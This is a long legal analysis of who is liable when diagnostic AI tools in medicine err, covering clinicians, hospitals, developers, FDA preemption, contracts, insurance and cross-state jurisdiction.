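A court that chooses Ohio's law over California's must still work out how Ohio's law applies to AI, and no state has much law on the subject. Suppose that everyone is in one state, and a radiologist using advisory AI misses a tumour on a scan. The patient could sue the radiologist, the hospital that installed the tool (the deployer) or the company that built it (the developer). Under present law, the radiologist is the easiest to sue, partly because it is so difficult to sue the other two.

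There are few precedents even in radiology, where AI is already heavily used, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). Lawyers therefore rely mostly on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

### The clinician's standard of care

A physician who uses AI must meet the same professional standard as one who doesn't. In applying that standard, a court would also consider the tool's output, how much reason the physician had to trust it, and whether there was time to check it.

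*Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, which the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted in April 2024, makes the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI and accountable "for any harms that occur." A physician who follows a recommendation should be able to give a reason. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who overrules a recommendation should write down why, and the reason should generally be that following it would have meant substandard care. The physician can't ignore the output, because the record has to show what they did with it.

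For "black box" tools, whose workings are too complex for anyone to follow, the guidance does not require the physician to explain the calculation step by step. The physician should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its answer. This is difficult for a radiologist, who can explain why a shadow looks like a tumour but not why a neural network gave it a high score. It is easier to explain why acting on the score was sensible, and that is closer to what a court would ask.

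State medical boards may adopt all, part or none of this guidance, but a patient's lawyer can still offer it as evidence of what the profession expects. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected that the guidance would make the physician "solely liable" and argued for shared liability (Payne, 2024, *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*). He slightly overstated its effect, since a medical board cannot release a hospital or developer from liability. But Glenn Cohen, who teaches health law at Harvard, was also surprised by how much responsibility the guidance placed on physicians.

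### Right or wrong, followed or overruled

Malpractice claims come from cases where the clinician follows a wrong output from the AI tool or overrules a correct one. If the clinician follows a correct output, the patient gets the correct diagnosis and normally has nothing to sue over. Overruling a wrong output does no harm either, except perhaps the cost of an extra scan.

If an AI tool marks a chest scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and the patient turns out to have lung cancer, the tool's error is not in itself a defence for the radiologist. The patient still has to prove that a competent radiologist would have found the cancer on that scan. If it was too faint for that, the radiologist was not negligent, and the patient can recover only from the hospital or the developer, if from anyone. When a clinician follows a false alarm instead, the injury comes from an unnecessary biopsy or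 drug. Utah's draft legislation would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output met the standard of care unless the error was reasonably detectable, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

Suppose an AI tool correctly flags a brain bleed, but the radiologist looks again and reports no bleed, and the patient is badly hurt. The patient would usually struggle to prove that the radiologist should have seen the bleed, but here the hospital's own system has a record of the alert. Cohen told Payne that a physician's lawyer would not want a jury to hear testimony about ignored alerts that could have saved the patient.

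The flag does not decide the case legally, though, because competent radiologists routinely overrule flags. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, asked 65 radiologists who read scans remotely about such a tool. Only 12 agreed that its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. About half said they trusted the tool when it agreed with their first impression, but two said they trusted it when it conflicted with that impression.

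As AI tools improve, radiologists who overrule them will find it harder to show that they acted reasonably. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, an article set in the United Kingdom, argues that refusing to defer would still not be automatically negligent, even if the machine outperformed the average physician. Under its approach, negligence depends on what a person could reasonably understand and act on. This seems right, because a tool that is better on average can still be worse on a particular scan, and the radiologist may know about an old operation that explains an odd shadow. But a radiologist who overrules a very accurate tool without any such reason has a weak case.

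When an AI recommends treatment, it also matters whether the recommended care is standard. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which the patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants held physicians less liable for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give nonstandard care did not similarly reduce how liable participants held them.

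A clinician might also be negligent for not using AI. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes this as an emerging argument that applies to tools that have become highly accurate or standard in their field. Courts have occasionally required more care than medical custom did. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a 32-year-old woman a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The judges stressed that the test was inexpensive and harmless. An AI tool that sends healthy people for further scans is not harmless in the same way, so *Helling* does not yet offer much support for a patient who claims that a clinician should have used one.

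### How mock jurors treat an overruled flag

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues have run two experiments on how potential jurors judge liability when a clinician uses AI. The first appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. 2 Minute Medicine reports a total of 1,334 participants, all English-speaking adults living in the United States. They read about a malpractice suit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist was wrong in every version, and the researchers varied only what the AI had found and what participants knew about its error rate.

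The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, had 282 participants and used the brain bleed again. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the scenario. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding much worse, the treating physician orders a scan to rule out a bleed. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed, and the drug causes irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist reads it first without the AI and then with the flag, and misses the bleed both times.

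| Experiment | What participants read about the missed bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| *NEJM AI* (652 adults) | No AI in the case | 56.3% |
| *NEJM AI* | AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| *NEJM AI* | AI had flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |
| *Nature Health* (282 adults) | One reading, with the AI's flag | about 75% (106 of 142) |
| *Nature Health* | One reading without the AI, then one with its flag | about 53% (74 of 140) |

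In the first experiment, the AI's flag reduced the share of mock jurors siding with the radiologist by nearly 17 percentage points, although the scan and the radiologist's mistake were the same. The result was similar in the lung cancer case, where 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. But according to Penn State's summary of the earlier research, mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had reached the same mistaken conclusion.

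Telling participants about false alarms more than cancelled the effect of the flag. They may have been too forgiving, because a flag that is right half the time is still a serious warning when the next step is a drug that worsens bleeding. Even so, a defence lawyer who has the tool's error rate clearly should put it before the jury.

Radiologists who first read the scan without the AI were blamed about as much as those who had no AI. Perhaps two readings seem more careful than one, or the first reading shows the radiologist wasn't just ignoring the software. But the extra reading takes time, and a third of the radiologists in the 2026 survey already thought the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits. A quicker way to avoid blame is to order another test whenever the tool flags something. Bernstein warned Bettelheim about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises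 costs and worries patients.

Unlike jurors at a trial, participants read a short scenario online and heard no competing experts. They could blame only the radiologist, because the scenarios left out the hospital and the developer as defendants. In both experiments, the AI correctly flagged an abnormality and the radiologist overruled it. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality too. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* points out that most radiology suits never reach a jury. But lawyers consider what a jury might do when they settle claims, so a difference of 17 points could still affect settlement amounts.

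Giving jurors more defendants might not help the physician much. Bettelheim reports that Johns Hopkins researchers, writing in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attributed this to people seeing the human operator as the one in control.

### The hospital that installed the tool

A hospital can be liable for its own negligence as well as its employees'. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court said a hospital must keep its facilities and equipment safe and adequate, choose competent physicians, oversee the care of its patients, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. The duties concerning equipment and rules easily cover an AI tool, though no reported decision seems to have applied any of the four duties to one yet.

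A hospital's first task is to choose a tool suited to its patients. If it buys a tool that the developer tested only on adults and then uses it on children, no radiologist can fully correct that mistake.

Configuration is less obvious. Some products let the hospital decide how suspicious a scan must look before the tool flags it. Suppose a hospital does 10,000 head scans, of which 200 show a bleed. At a sensitive setting, the tool flags 190 of the bleeds and 800 healthy scans. At a stricter setting, it flags 160 bleeds and 160 healthy scans. The stricter setting saves radiologists 640 false alarms but leaves 30 more bleeds unflagged. A hospital could defend either choice, but it should make that choice knowingly. At the stricter setting, half the flags are false alarms, which is the rate the mock jurors heard about.

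A tool's performance can also change after installation, such as when the hospital replaces its scanners or the developer updates the model, and a hospital that never checks will miss the change. Radiologists also need to know which conditions the tool does not look for, or they may take the absence of a flag as a sign that those conditions are absent. In its guidance, FSMB asks hospitals and others who select these tools to educate physicians about them, give physicians performance reports and regularly review how well the tools work.

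In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published more detailed guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance is voluntary, as is the certification programme that the Joint Commission has built on it, and a court would treat it as evidence of reasonable practice. *AI Governance in Health Care*, an alert for hospital lawyers from the law firm Baker Donelson, has a heading that calls the guidance a new standard of care, which is premature. Even so, such evidence is very useful to a patient's lawyer, and a hospital that adopts the guidance and then neglects it may be in a worse position than one that never had a policy.

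The same alert advises hospitals to test a tool locally even when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it. According to the alert, 40% of hospitals have "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval. Because the hospital has not selected or configured these tools, a claim against it would have to rest on its failure to set or enforce rules.

The patient's main difficulty is proving causation. If a hospital failed to monitor its tool and the tool then missed a tumour, the patient has to show that proper monitoring would have revealed the problem in time, that the hospital would then have fixed or removed the tool, and that the radiologist would then have found the tumour. The hospital will reply that a qualified radiologist read the scan anyway. Strict product liability seldom helps the patient, because most courts treat a hospital as a provider of services, not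 a seller of the products it uses. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took that view in *Cafazzo v. Central Medical Health Services* (1995), a case about a defective jaw implant.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA adopted a policy in November 2026 that hospitals, insurers and vendors should be responsible for harm from tools that physicians have to use. The AMA also wants legislation to protect physicians who used an AI product as intended. It speaks for its members, but it has a point about compulsory tools. A radiologist who must use a particular product, at a setting someone else chose and with a few minutes for each scan, has much less control than the word "review" implies. A shield for every physician who used the product as intended is harder to justify, because it could also protect one who accepted an obviously wrong answer.

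### Is diagnostic software a product?

A patient who wants to hold the developer strictly liable must first persuade a court that the software is a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product law covers tangible goods, and other things if people distribute and use them in much the same way. Courts have been wary of treating information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick and eat wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be different.

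Later cases point in both directions. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a man whom a New Jersey court had released before trial was accused of murder, and the victim's mother sued the foundation behind the risk score that judges used in such decisions. The Third Circuit held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially and amounted to information and guidance. A score for a patient's risk of sepsis looks rather similar, except that a company sells it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed over a chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide, so far as they concerned the design of the app and not the ideas it expressed. (European Union law has settled the point by expressly counting software as a product.)

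The case for treating diagnostic tools as products is stronger than it is for a book or a bail score, because hospitals buy the tools for a specific function and federal law treats many of them as medical devices. The developer's best reply is probably that the patient is complaining about a wrong answer, which is information rather than a product. If a court accepts that argument, the patient can still sue for ordinary negligence but must prove that the developer was careless, for example in testing the tool.

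Even if a court accepts that the software is a product, the patient must still identify a defect. Every copy of a program is normally the same, so there is rarely a manufacturing defect, and the claim has to be about the design or the warnings. In many states, a design claim requires a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury. For an AI tool, this might be a model trained on more varied scans, and the patient would need an expert to show that it was feasible and would have caught the missed tumour. This is easier to prove if the developer's previous version flagged the same scan correctly, because the alternative design then already exists.

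### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

A manufacturer must also warn about risks that it knows or should know of. For prescription drugs and medical devices, nearly every state applies the learned intermediary rule, which lets the manufacturer meet this duty by warning the clinician. The reasoning is that a physician understands the warning and can weigh it for a particular patient. The patient can still sue the manufacturer if the warning was inadequate and a better one would have changed what the physician did.

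Advisory AI suits this rule fairly well, since a clinician stands between the tool and the patient. But a notice that results may be inaccurate doesn't help a radiologist. An adequate warning would presumably explain which kinds of patient the tool performs badly on and how often it misses a problem or raises a false alarm. The warning also has to reach the right person, but a developer usually deals with a hospital's purchasing and IT departments, and the radiologist may see only a coloured box on a scan. Courts would have to decide whether warning the hospital was enough.

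The physician's testimony matters a great deal to the patient's claim against the developer. A radiologist who testifies that they would have looked harder had they known the tool missed small bleeds supports that claim and also offers an excuse for their own mistake. If a warning would not have changed what the radiologist did, the claim fails on causation. A physician and a developer who are both defendants therefore have opposite interests.

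Federal rules had begun to give clinicians access to some of this information. From January 2025, health record systems with predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, had to make 31 facts about each tool available to users to qualify for federal certification. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what the facts covered, including the tool's intended patients, known risks, underlying data and performance. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. In October 2026 the federal health department finalised ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, which ends both duties at the end of December 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, calls the disclosures AI "model cards" and reports an expected saving of $1.55 billion from the whole rule.

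Ending a federal duty to disclose does not by itself end a developer's duty under state law to warn, and a developer that now discloses less could make itself easier to sue. The immediate effect is that clinicians and hospitals lose a standard source for the kind of performance figures that changed many minds in Bernstein's first experiment. A radiologist facing trial can demand these figures from the developer through the court, but that is too late to help in deciding whether to believe a flag, so hospitals will have to ask for them when they negotiate the contract.

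### When federal approval blocks the claim

Federal preemption can block a claim against a developer before a court considers the software's design. Since 1976, federal law has barred states from subjecting a medical device to safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury verdict against a manufacturer counts as a state requirement because it in effect penalizes the manufacturer for not making the device differently. Preemption therefore depends on whether the FDA has imposed its own requirements on the device, which depends on how the device came to market.

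In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The catheter had received premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, which requires the manufacturer to show reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. After approval, the manufacturer must go back to the agency before changing the design or label in ways that affect safety. The US Supreme Court held that federal law preempted Riegel's design and warning claims because a jury could not second-guess the FDA's approval. His doctor had inflated the balloon past the limit on its label, in a type of artery the label said to avoid. Preemption protects only the manufacturer, so in a case like this the doctor is the obvious remaining defendant.

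In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. Medtronic had used the quicker route to market, 510(k) clearance, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Supreme Court observed that this review took an average of 20 hours, against 1,200 for premarket approval, and assessed equivalence, not safety. Because the FDA had not required the pacemaker to have any particular design, state requirements did not conflict with a federal design requirement, and Lohr could sue.

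| Route to market | What the FDA decides | State injury claims against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | The device is safe and effective in this specific form | Mostly barred |
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to an existing one | Usually allowed |
| De Novo classification | A new type of device with low or moderate risk can be sold under set controls | Unsettled, and likely to depend on how specific the controls are |
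| Not a device | Nothing | No preemption under the device statute |

The FDA had authorised more than 1,400 AI-enabled devices by March 2026, according to Baker Donelson. The great majority came through 510(k) clearance, so *Lohr* is the more important case for AI. Early software for finding abnormalities on mammograms needed premarket approval, but in 2020 the FDA moved this type of software to the 510(k) route. The change made it easier to sell but took away the best defence its developers could have had in court.

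Even when a device has premarket approval, plaintiffs can sue its developer under state law for breaking the FDA's own requirements, because a state that enforces the same rule adds nothing to it. AI may lead to more of these claims than catheters did. The FDA lets developers agree with it in advance on a plan for future updates, and a developer that changes its model beyond that plan has arguably sold a product the agency never approved.

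The category in the last row of the table has been growing. The 2016 law on decision-support software does not exempt tools that analyse medical images, so a program that reads scans remains a device. Tools that work from the patient's notes can fall outside device law, and the FDA's January 2026 guidance makes this easier. According to Baker Donelson, the agency will not enforce the device rules against an otherwise qualifying tool merely because it gives one recommendation instead of a list of options, provided that a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. The FDA still treats software for time-critical decisions as riskier.

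Lighter regulation gives developers little help in a lawsuit, because a developer whose tool never went through FDA review cannot argue that a verdict would contradict the FDA. Patients also have a weaker case, with no federal file of test results to cite and no federal requirement they can accuse the developer of breaking.

### The cases so far

The most informative decision involves software much simpler than today's AI. HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas, licensed a heart-screening programme to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. The clinic's staff gave each patient up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to Austin, where HeartWise's staff entered them into software that marked each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise looked at the report before it went back to the clinic.

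Joshua Sampson, 29, went to the clinic in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The report on his heart ultrasound listed his measurements as normal. One of the clinic's doctors reviewed the report, but he said nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself before Sampson died. Sampson's mother testified that a nurse practitioner had in effect given him a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died that October from another congenital heart condition.

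His widow sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise. A trial judge ruled for all of them without a trial. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons, but let the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors continue because they had never been properly before the trial judge. Bettelheim attributes the result for HeartWise to a licensing agreement that left medical decisions to the doctors, but leaves out that the court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise.

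Sampson's family had looked at HeartWise's website before booking, and his mother said they had read a sign and a brochure in the waiting room. In the brochure, HeartWise claimed that the assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". HeartWise told the court that its programme was for screening, not diagnosis. The judges found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether Sampson had reasonably relied on the company's statements about its programme. A developer that promises a diagnosis directly to patients cannot easily avoid liability by blaming the doctor who bought the software.

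*Sampson* also shows how hard it can be to identify what went wrong. The software compared measurements with set thresholds, and it could have done so correctly even if the measurements were wrong or irrelevant. The AMA has the same concern about newer tools, which may make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results that the physician cannot check.

In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim against the maker of the software a hospital's doctors used to enter orders, whose confusing screen had allegedly led to a gap in a patient's care after surgery. Such software differs greatly from a diagnostic tool, but the case suggests that developers are easier to hold liable for a badly designed screen, which a jury can look at, than for a model whose errors an expert must explain.

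### Contracts and insurance

The hospital and the developer have usually agreed beforehand how to divide the loss, whatever a court decides about fault. They do this mainly through three kinds of contract clause. A disclaimer provides that the clinician makes the decisions and the tool only supports them. A liability cap limits what the developer can owe the hospital, often to about a year's fees. An indemnity works as it does in remote-reading contracts.

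Suppose a hospital pays $120,000 a year for a tool. A patient wins $2 million, and the jury puts 40% of the fault on the developer and 60% on the hospital and its staff. The patient can collect the developer's $800,000 share from the developer regardless of the contract. But if the hospital had promised to indemnify the developer, it must reimburse that $800,000, and may end up paying nearly all of the judgment. If the developer had instead promised to indemnify the hospital, it would owe the hospital its losses, but a cap of one year's fees could reduce that to $120,000.

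It is hard to establish how common the harshest terms are because most of these contracts are confidential. An opinion piece on the physicians' website KevinMD (2026) complains that some vendors' terms put the whole risk of the model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. It argues that disclaiming all liability was acceptable for software that booked appointments, but "it doesn't work when software writes a suicide risk assessment." Baker Donelson advises hospitals to ask vendors for indemnities covering privacy, security, intellectual property and regulatory violations. The list omits injury to patients, possibly because vendors would not agree to cover it.

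In October 2026 the AMA published a framework that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to stand between patients and harm when so much about these tools is outside their control. The framework is not binding, so a large hospital system can perhaps use it in negotiations, but a small practice that accepts a vendor's standard terms online cannot.

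Insurers have also started to limit their exposure to AI claims. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the US insurance industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury arising from generative AI. In 2025, W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI by anyone, intended for several kinds of professional and management coverage.

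These exclusions probably threaten developers and hospitals more than individual physicians. A malpractice policy covers a physician's professional services, which include reading a scan whether or not software has marked it first. A physician should still check for an AI exclusion at renewal, particularly if the insurer's application asked which tools the practice uses. Developers often rely on technology policies, which commonly exclude bodily injury because they are usually meant to cover customers' financial losses. If a developer's general liability policy also excludes generative AI, the developer may have no coverage under either policy for a patient's injury.

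The AMA wants laws that would require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. Without such laws, a patient could win a judgment against a small developer over a defective tool and find that the company has neither the insurance nor the money to pay it. A careful lawyer will therefore keep the radiologist in the case, since the radiologist is likely to have insurance that will pay.

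## Which telemedicine rules carry over to AI tools used across state lines?

States already have rules for defendants who are far away and may be uninsured, because remote physicians can be both. Some people would extend those rules to AI. *The AI Medical Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group, explicitly compares AI with telemedicine. The institute lists telemedicine among the changes that medicine absorbed through supervised practice, and it would govern AI in the same way. But a good deal of telemedicine grew because states tolerated telephone calls and, in the pandemic, suspended their rules, neither of which is supervised practice.

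The consumer group Public Citizen and ten other organisations take nearly the opposite view of medical AI in a letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards, *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*. They do not discuss telemedicine, but they object to treating software as a kind of practitioner, which the Cicero Institute's comparison requires. They write that "no software application holds a medical license" and that none takes on a physician's ethical duties.

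Some telemedicine rules could suit AI even if others do not. The five that matter most here each depend on some fact about physicians that may not be true of software. Whether a rule carries over can also depend on the situation: an Ohio clinician using a California developer's tool on an Ohio patient (A), a Tennessee clinician using it on that patient (B), or the patient using it alone (C). No court seems to have applied any of the five to an AI diagnostic tool, so the conclusions here are inferences, mostly from cases about doctors, cars, batteries and online shops.

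### The law of the patient's state

For physicians, licensing follows the patient's location, and the choice of law usually does too. This works only if the people providing care know where the patient is or could find out.

In situation A, the clinician and hospital know where the patient is. The Ohio medical board's rules and the state's malpractice law apply to them as they would without the software, even if the program runs on a computer in Oregon. In situation B, the Tennessee clinician has to establish where the patient is, as for any video visit. The telehealth company can automate this by asking for the patient's location and refusing to start the session if the clinician isn't permitted to practise there. In situation C, an app can ask the patient or read the phone's location.

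The developer may know less than the deployer about where the patient is. In situation B, the developer's customer is a telehealth company in Tennessee, which may remove the patient's address before sending a scan for analysis. The developer then learns the patient's state only if the company passes it on.

Ohio law would probably govern a claim against the developer as well, because courts use the same methods to choose the law for product claims and malpractice claims. The developer could argue that California, where it designed and tested the tool, has a stronger connection to some issues, such as punitive damages.

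A state's malpractice statutes may protect the physician but not the developer. Suppose a Texas patient has $2 million in non-economic losses from a missed tumour, and the jury finds the physician and the developer equally responsible. The Texas cap would cut the physician's $1 million share to $250,000. The developer would probably owe its full $1 million, because a software company is not a physician or other healthcare provider under that statute. The location rule therefore carries over easily to the clinician and the deployer. It also determines which state's law governs the developer, but that law may treat the developer quite differently.

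### Advisory AI as an outside consultant

The consultation exception depends on the local physician actually making the decision. Advisory AI fits that arrangement well in situation A, because the Ohio radiologist adopts or rejects the tool's assessment of an identified patient and answers to the Ohio board either way.

The reasoning behind the exception carries over to AI tools better than its wording does. The statutes excuse people who are licensed elsewhere, and software holds no licence. Some also set limits that software in a busy hospital would quickly exceed, such as Alabama's ten days or ten patients a year. Those limits stop an outside physician from building up a local practice without a licence. A tool that reads every scan in a hospital has a large local practice by design, so the only argument for excusing it is that a local clinician reviews its output.

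The Cicero Institute's bill would write a similar exception into law. It requires no licence for advisory AI used in preventive care or for chronic and non-critical conditions. For critical or urgent conditions, the tool stays exempt if it takes no clinical action by itself and is not intended, presented or reasonably relied on as a substitute for professional judgement. Under that test, a developer could lose the exemption because of how its customers use the tool, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

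Public Citizen and its co-signatories also want diagnoses and treatment recommendations to remain attributable to a licensed clinician who "meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances". They warn that busy hospitals may press clinicians to approve outputs too quickly to review them properly. Medical boards should therefore require records of when clinicians override or reject an output.

Such records would help a board decide whether the consultant analogy holds in a particular hospital, but they can be ambiguous. A radiologist who has accepted 2,000 outputs in a row may have stopped checking them, or the tool may have been accurate and the scans easy. The time spent on each scan would help distinguish the two.

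In situation B, using the software does not give a clinician any legal permission they otherwise lack. A Tennessee physician with an Ohio licence is in the same position as an Ohio physician. If the Tennessee physician is only advising an Ohio colleague under the consultation exception, the colleague remains answerable for that advice, which may have come partly from a tool the colleague has never heard of, so a careful consultant would disclose its use.

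Situation C has no licensed clinician to adopt the advice, so the exception does not support leaving the tool unlicensed. The Cicero bill departs from telemedicine law here because its definition of advisory AI includes software that makes suggestions directly to patients, if the patients are expected to decide for themselves what to do. Under the bill, an app could apparently suggest a diagnosis for an Ohio patient's long-standing rash without a licence, while a Tennessee dermatologist who emailed the patient the same suggestion would normally need Ohio's permission.

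A developer also can't argue that it owes the patient no duty of care just because its tool needs no licence. A formal consultant who doesn't need a licence under the exception still owes that duty.

### Is the developer a consultant or a publisher?

In *Warren v. Dinter*, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a physician can owe a duty to someone who will foreseeably rely on the physician's professional acts. A patient might use the same reasoning against an AI developer. It would matter if the developer persuaded the court that it supplied information or a service. If the court treated the software as a product, the patient would hardly need it, because manufacturers have owed a duty of care to foreseeable users, including those who bought from a dealer, since *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916).

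The patient's best argument is that the developer behaves like a formal consultant. It receives the patient's scan, returns an opinion on that patient, charges for it, and knows that a clinician may act on it within minutes. In much the same circumstances, radiologists and pathologists owe duties to patients they never meet. A commercial laboratory may be an even closer comparison, since machines do much of its work. The North Carolina laboratory that misread a Maryland couple's prenatal test had no more personal contact with them than a software company would.

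The developer would rather be compared with the publisher of a medical textbook. Nobody at the company looks at the scan or forms a view about the patient. The company finished the model before the patient fell ill and supplied the same one to every hospital. In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co.* (1988), a nursing student injured herself by trying a constipation remedy from a nursing textbook, and a federal court in Maryland refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. *Winter*, the case about poisonous mushrooms, added that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books. Readers know that a textbook describes patients in general, and a clinician has to work out how it applies to a particular patient.

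Supplying the same product to everyone does not always protect a supplier from liability, however. Courts have held makers of aeronautical charts liable for errors that led to crashes, even though they sell identical copies to all their customers. The *Winter* judges accepted those decisions because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. A radiologist arguably uses tumour-marking software in the same way. Unlike a textbook, the software also answers a question about the specific scan the radiologist gives it.

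The result may depend on the state. Where the law requires a physician–patient relationship, a developer in situation A or B can truthfully say that it agreed only to supply a hospital or a telehealth company. In the few states where foreseeable harm can be enough without that relationship, the patient has the better argument, although the developer could repeat the *Warren* dissent's point that a trained clinician stood between the advice and the patient.

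Courts could also distinguish between kinds of mistake. If the tool analysed the wrong patient's file or an incomplete upload, the developer mishandled one person's case, as a laboratory does when it mixes up two samples. Comparing the developer to a consultant suits that kind of mistake. If the model misses small tumours in all patients because of how the developer trained it, the patient's complaint is about the design, which suits product liability law better.

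In situation C, the patient relies directly on the developer, with no clinician between them. The developer will cite a notice that the app does not give medical advice. That notice affects whether it was reasonable to rely on the app, but it would matter little if the company's advertisements had promised a diagnosis.

Under the statute the Cicero Institute proposes, a licensed company would have a provider–patient relationship, with a professional duty and civil liability, once it delivers its service to a specific patient who reasonably relies on it. This rule works for situation C. It helps much less in situation A when the patient never knew that software had read the scan, because that patient relied on the radiologist.

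### Suing the developer at home

Physicians sued in the patient's state often get the case dismissed for lack of jurisdiction by showing that the patient came to them, but a developer that sells its AI tool across the country can seldom use that defense.

The leading case on companies is *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court*, which the US Supreme Court decided 8–0 in March 2021. It combined two suits over car accidents in Montana and Minnesota. According to SCOTUSblog, Ford had assembled the Montana car in Kentucky and sold it to a dealer in Washington, and the car's first buyer was in Oregon. The Minnesota car had first gone to a dealer in North Dakota, and its fifth owner registered it in Minnesota. Ford argued that it had not designed, built or sold either car in the state where the accident happened.

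The justices let both suits proceed because Ford advertised, sold and serviced cars in both states. Those activities did not have to cause the accidents, because a claim need only "arise out of or relate to" a company's contacts with the state. If a company serves a state's market for a product and the product injures a resident there, the resident can sue there even if that particular item came from somewhere else.

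In *Wright v. Yackley*, a patient who had moved to Idaho could not sue her South Dakota doctor there over drugs he had prescribed. Like the cars in the Ford case, she had crossed state lines without the defendant's involvement. But Ford had its own large business in Montana, while the doctor had done no business in Idaho beyond mailing copies of old prescriptions. Judges in the medical cases also worried that doctors would stop treating travellers, a concern that does not apply to a car company.

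Courts have since begun to combine the two lines of cases. Gritman, the Idaho medical centre in *Cox*, argued that its advertising in Washington was unrelated to Susan Cox's death because she had been seeing her doctor since before Gritman took over the clinic. The judges relied on *Ford* to reject this argument. Under *Ford*, an injury can relate to a carmaker's advertisements even if the driver bought the car in another state, and the judges saw no reason to be stricter in a case about a clinic.

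In situation A, the Ohio patient has little need to rely on *Ford*, because the California developer sold its tool to an Ohio hospital. The case helps in situation B, where the developer sold this copy to a company in Tennessee. If the developer also markets the tool to hospitals in Ohio, the patient is in much the same position as the Montana driver. If it has no Ohio customers, its only link with Ohio may be that the Tennessee company's patient was there, which is probably not enough for jurisdiction.

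For tools that patients use directly, the closest case is the Ninth Circuit's *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025). Briskin, a Californian, bought clothes online on his iPhone in 2019. The payment form appeared to come from the retailer but actually came from Shopify, a Canadian company that provides software for online shops. He alleged that Shopify also put tracking files on his phone, built a profile of him and sold it. Shopify replied that it operates everywhere and had not aimed its conduct at California, where it had only 8% of its merchants.

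A trial judge and three appeal judges accepted that argument. A larger panel of the same appeals court reversed them and overruled its earlier decisions requiring a company to have singled out a state. The majority reasoned that otherwise a company could direct its business at all 50 states and avoid being sued over it in nearly all of them. Shopify had admitted that its technology could detect that Briskin's phone was in California. The majority acknowledged that Shopify might now face suits in every state, but said this would not be unfair.

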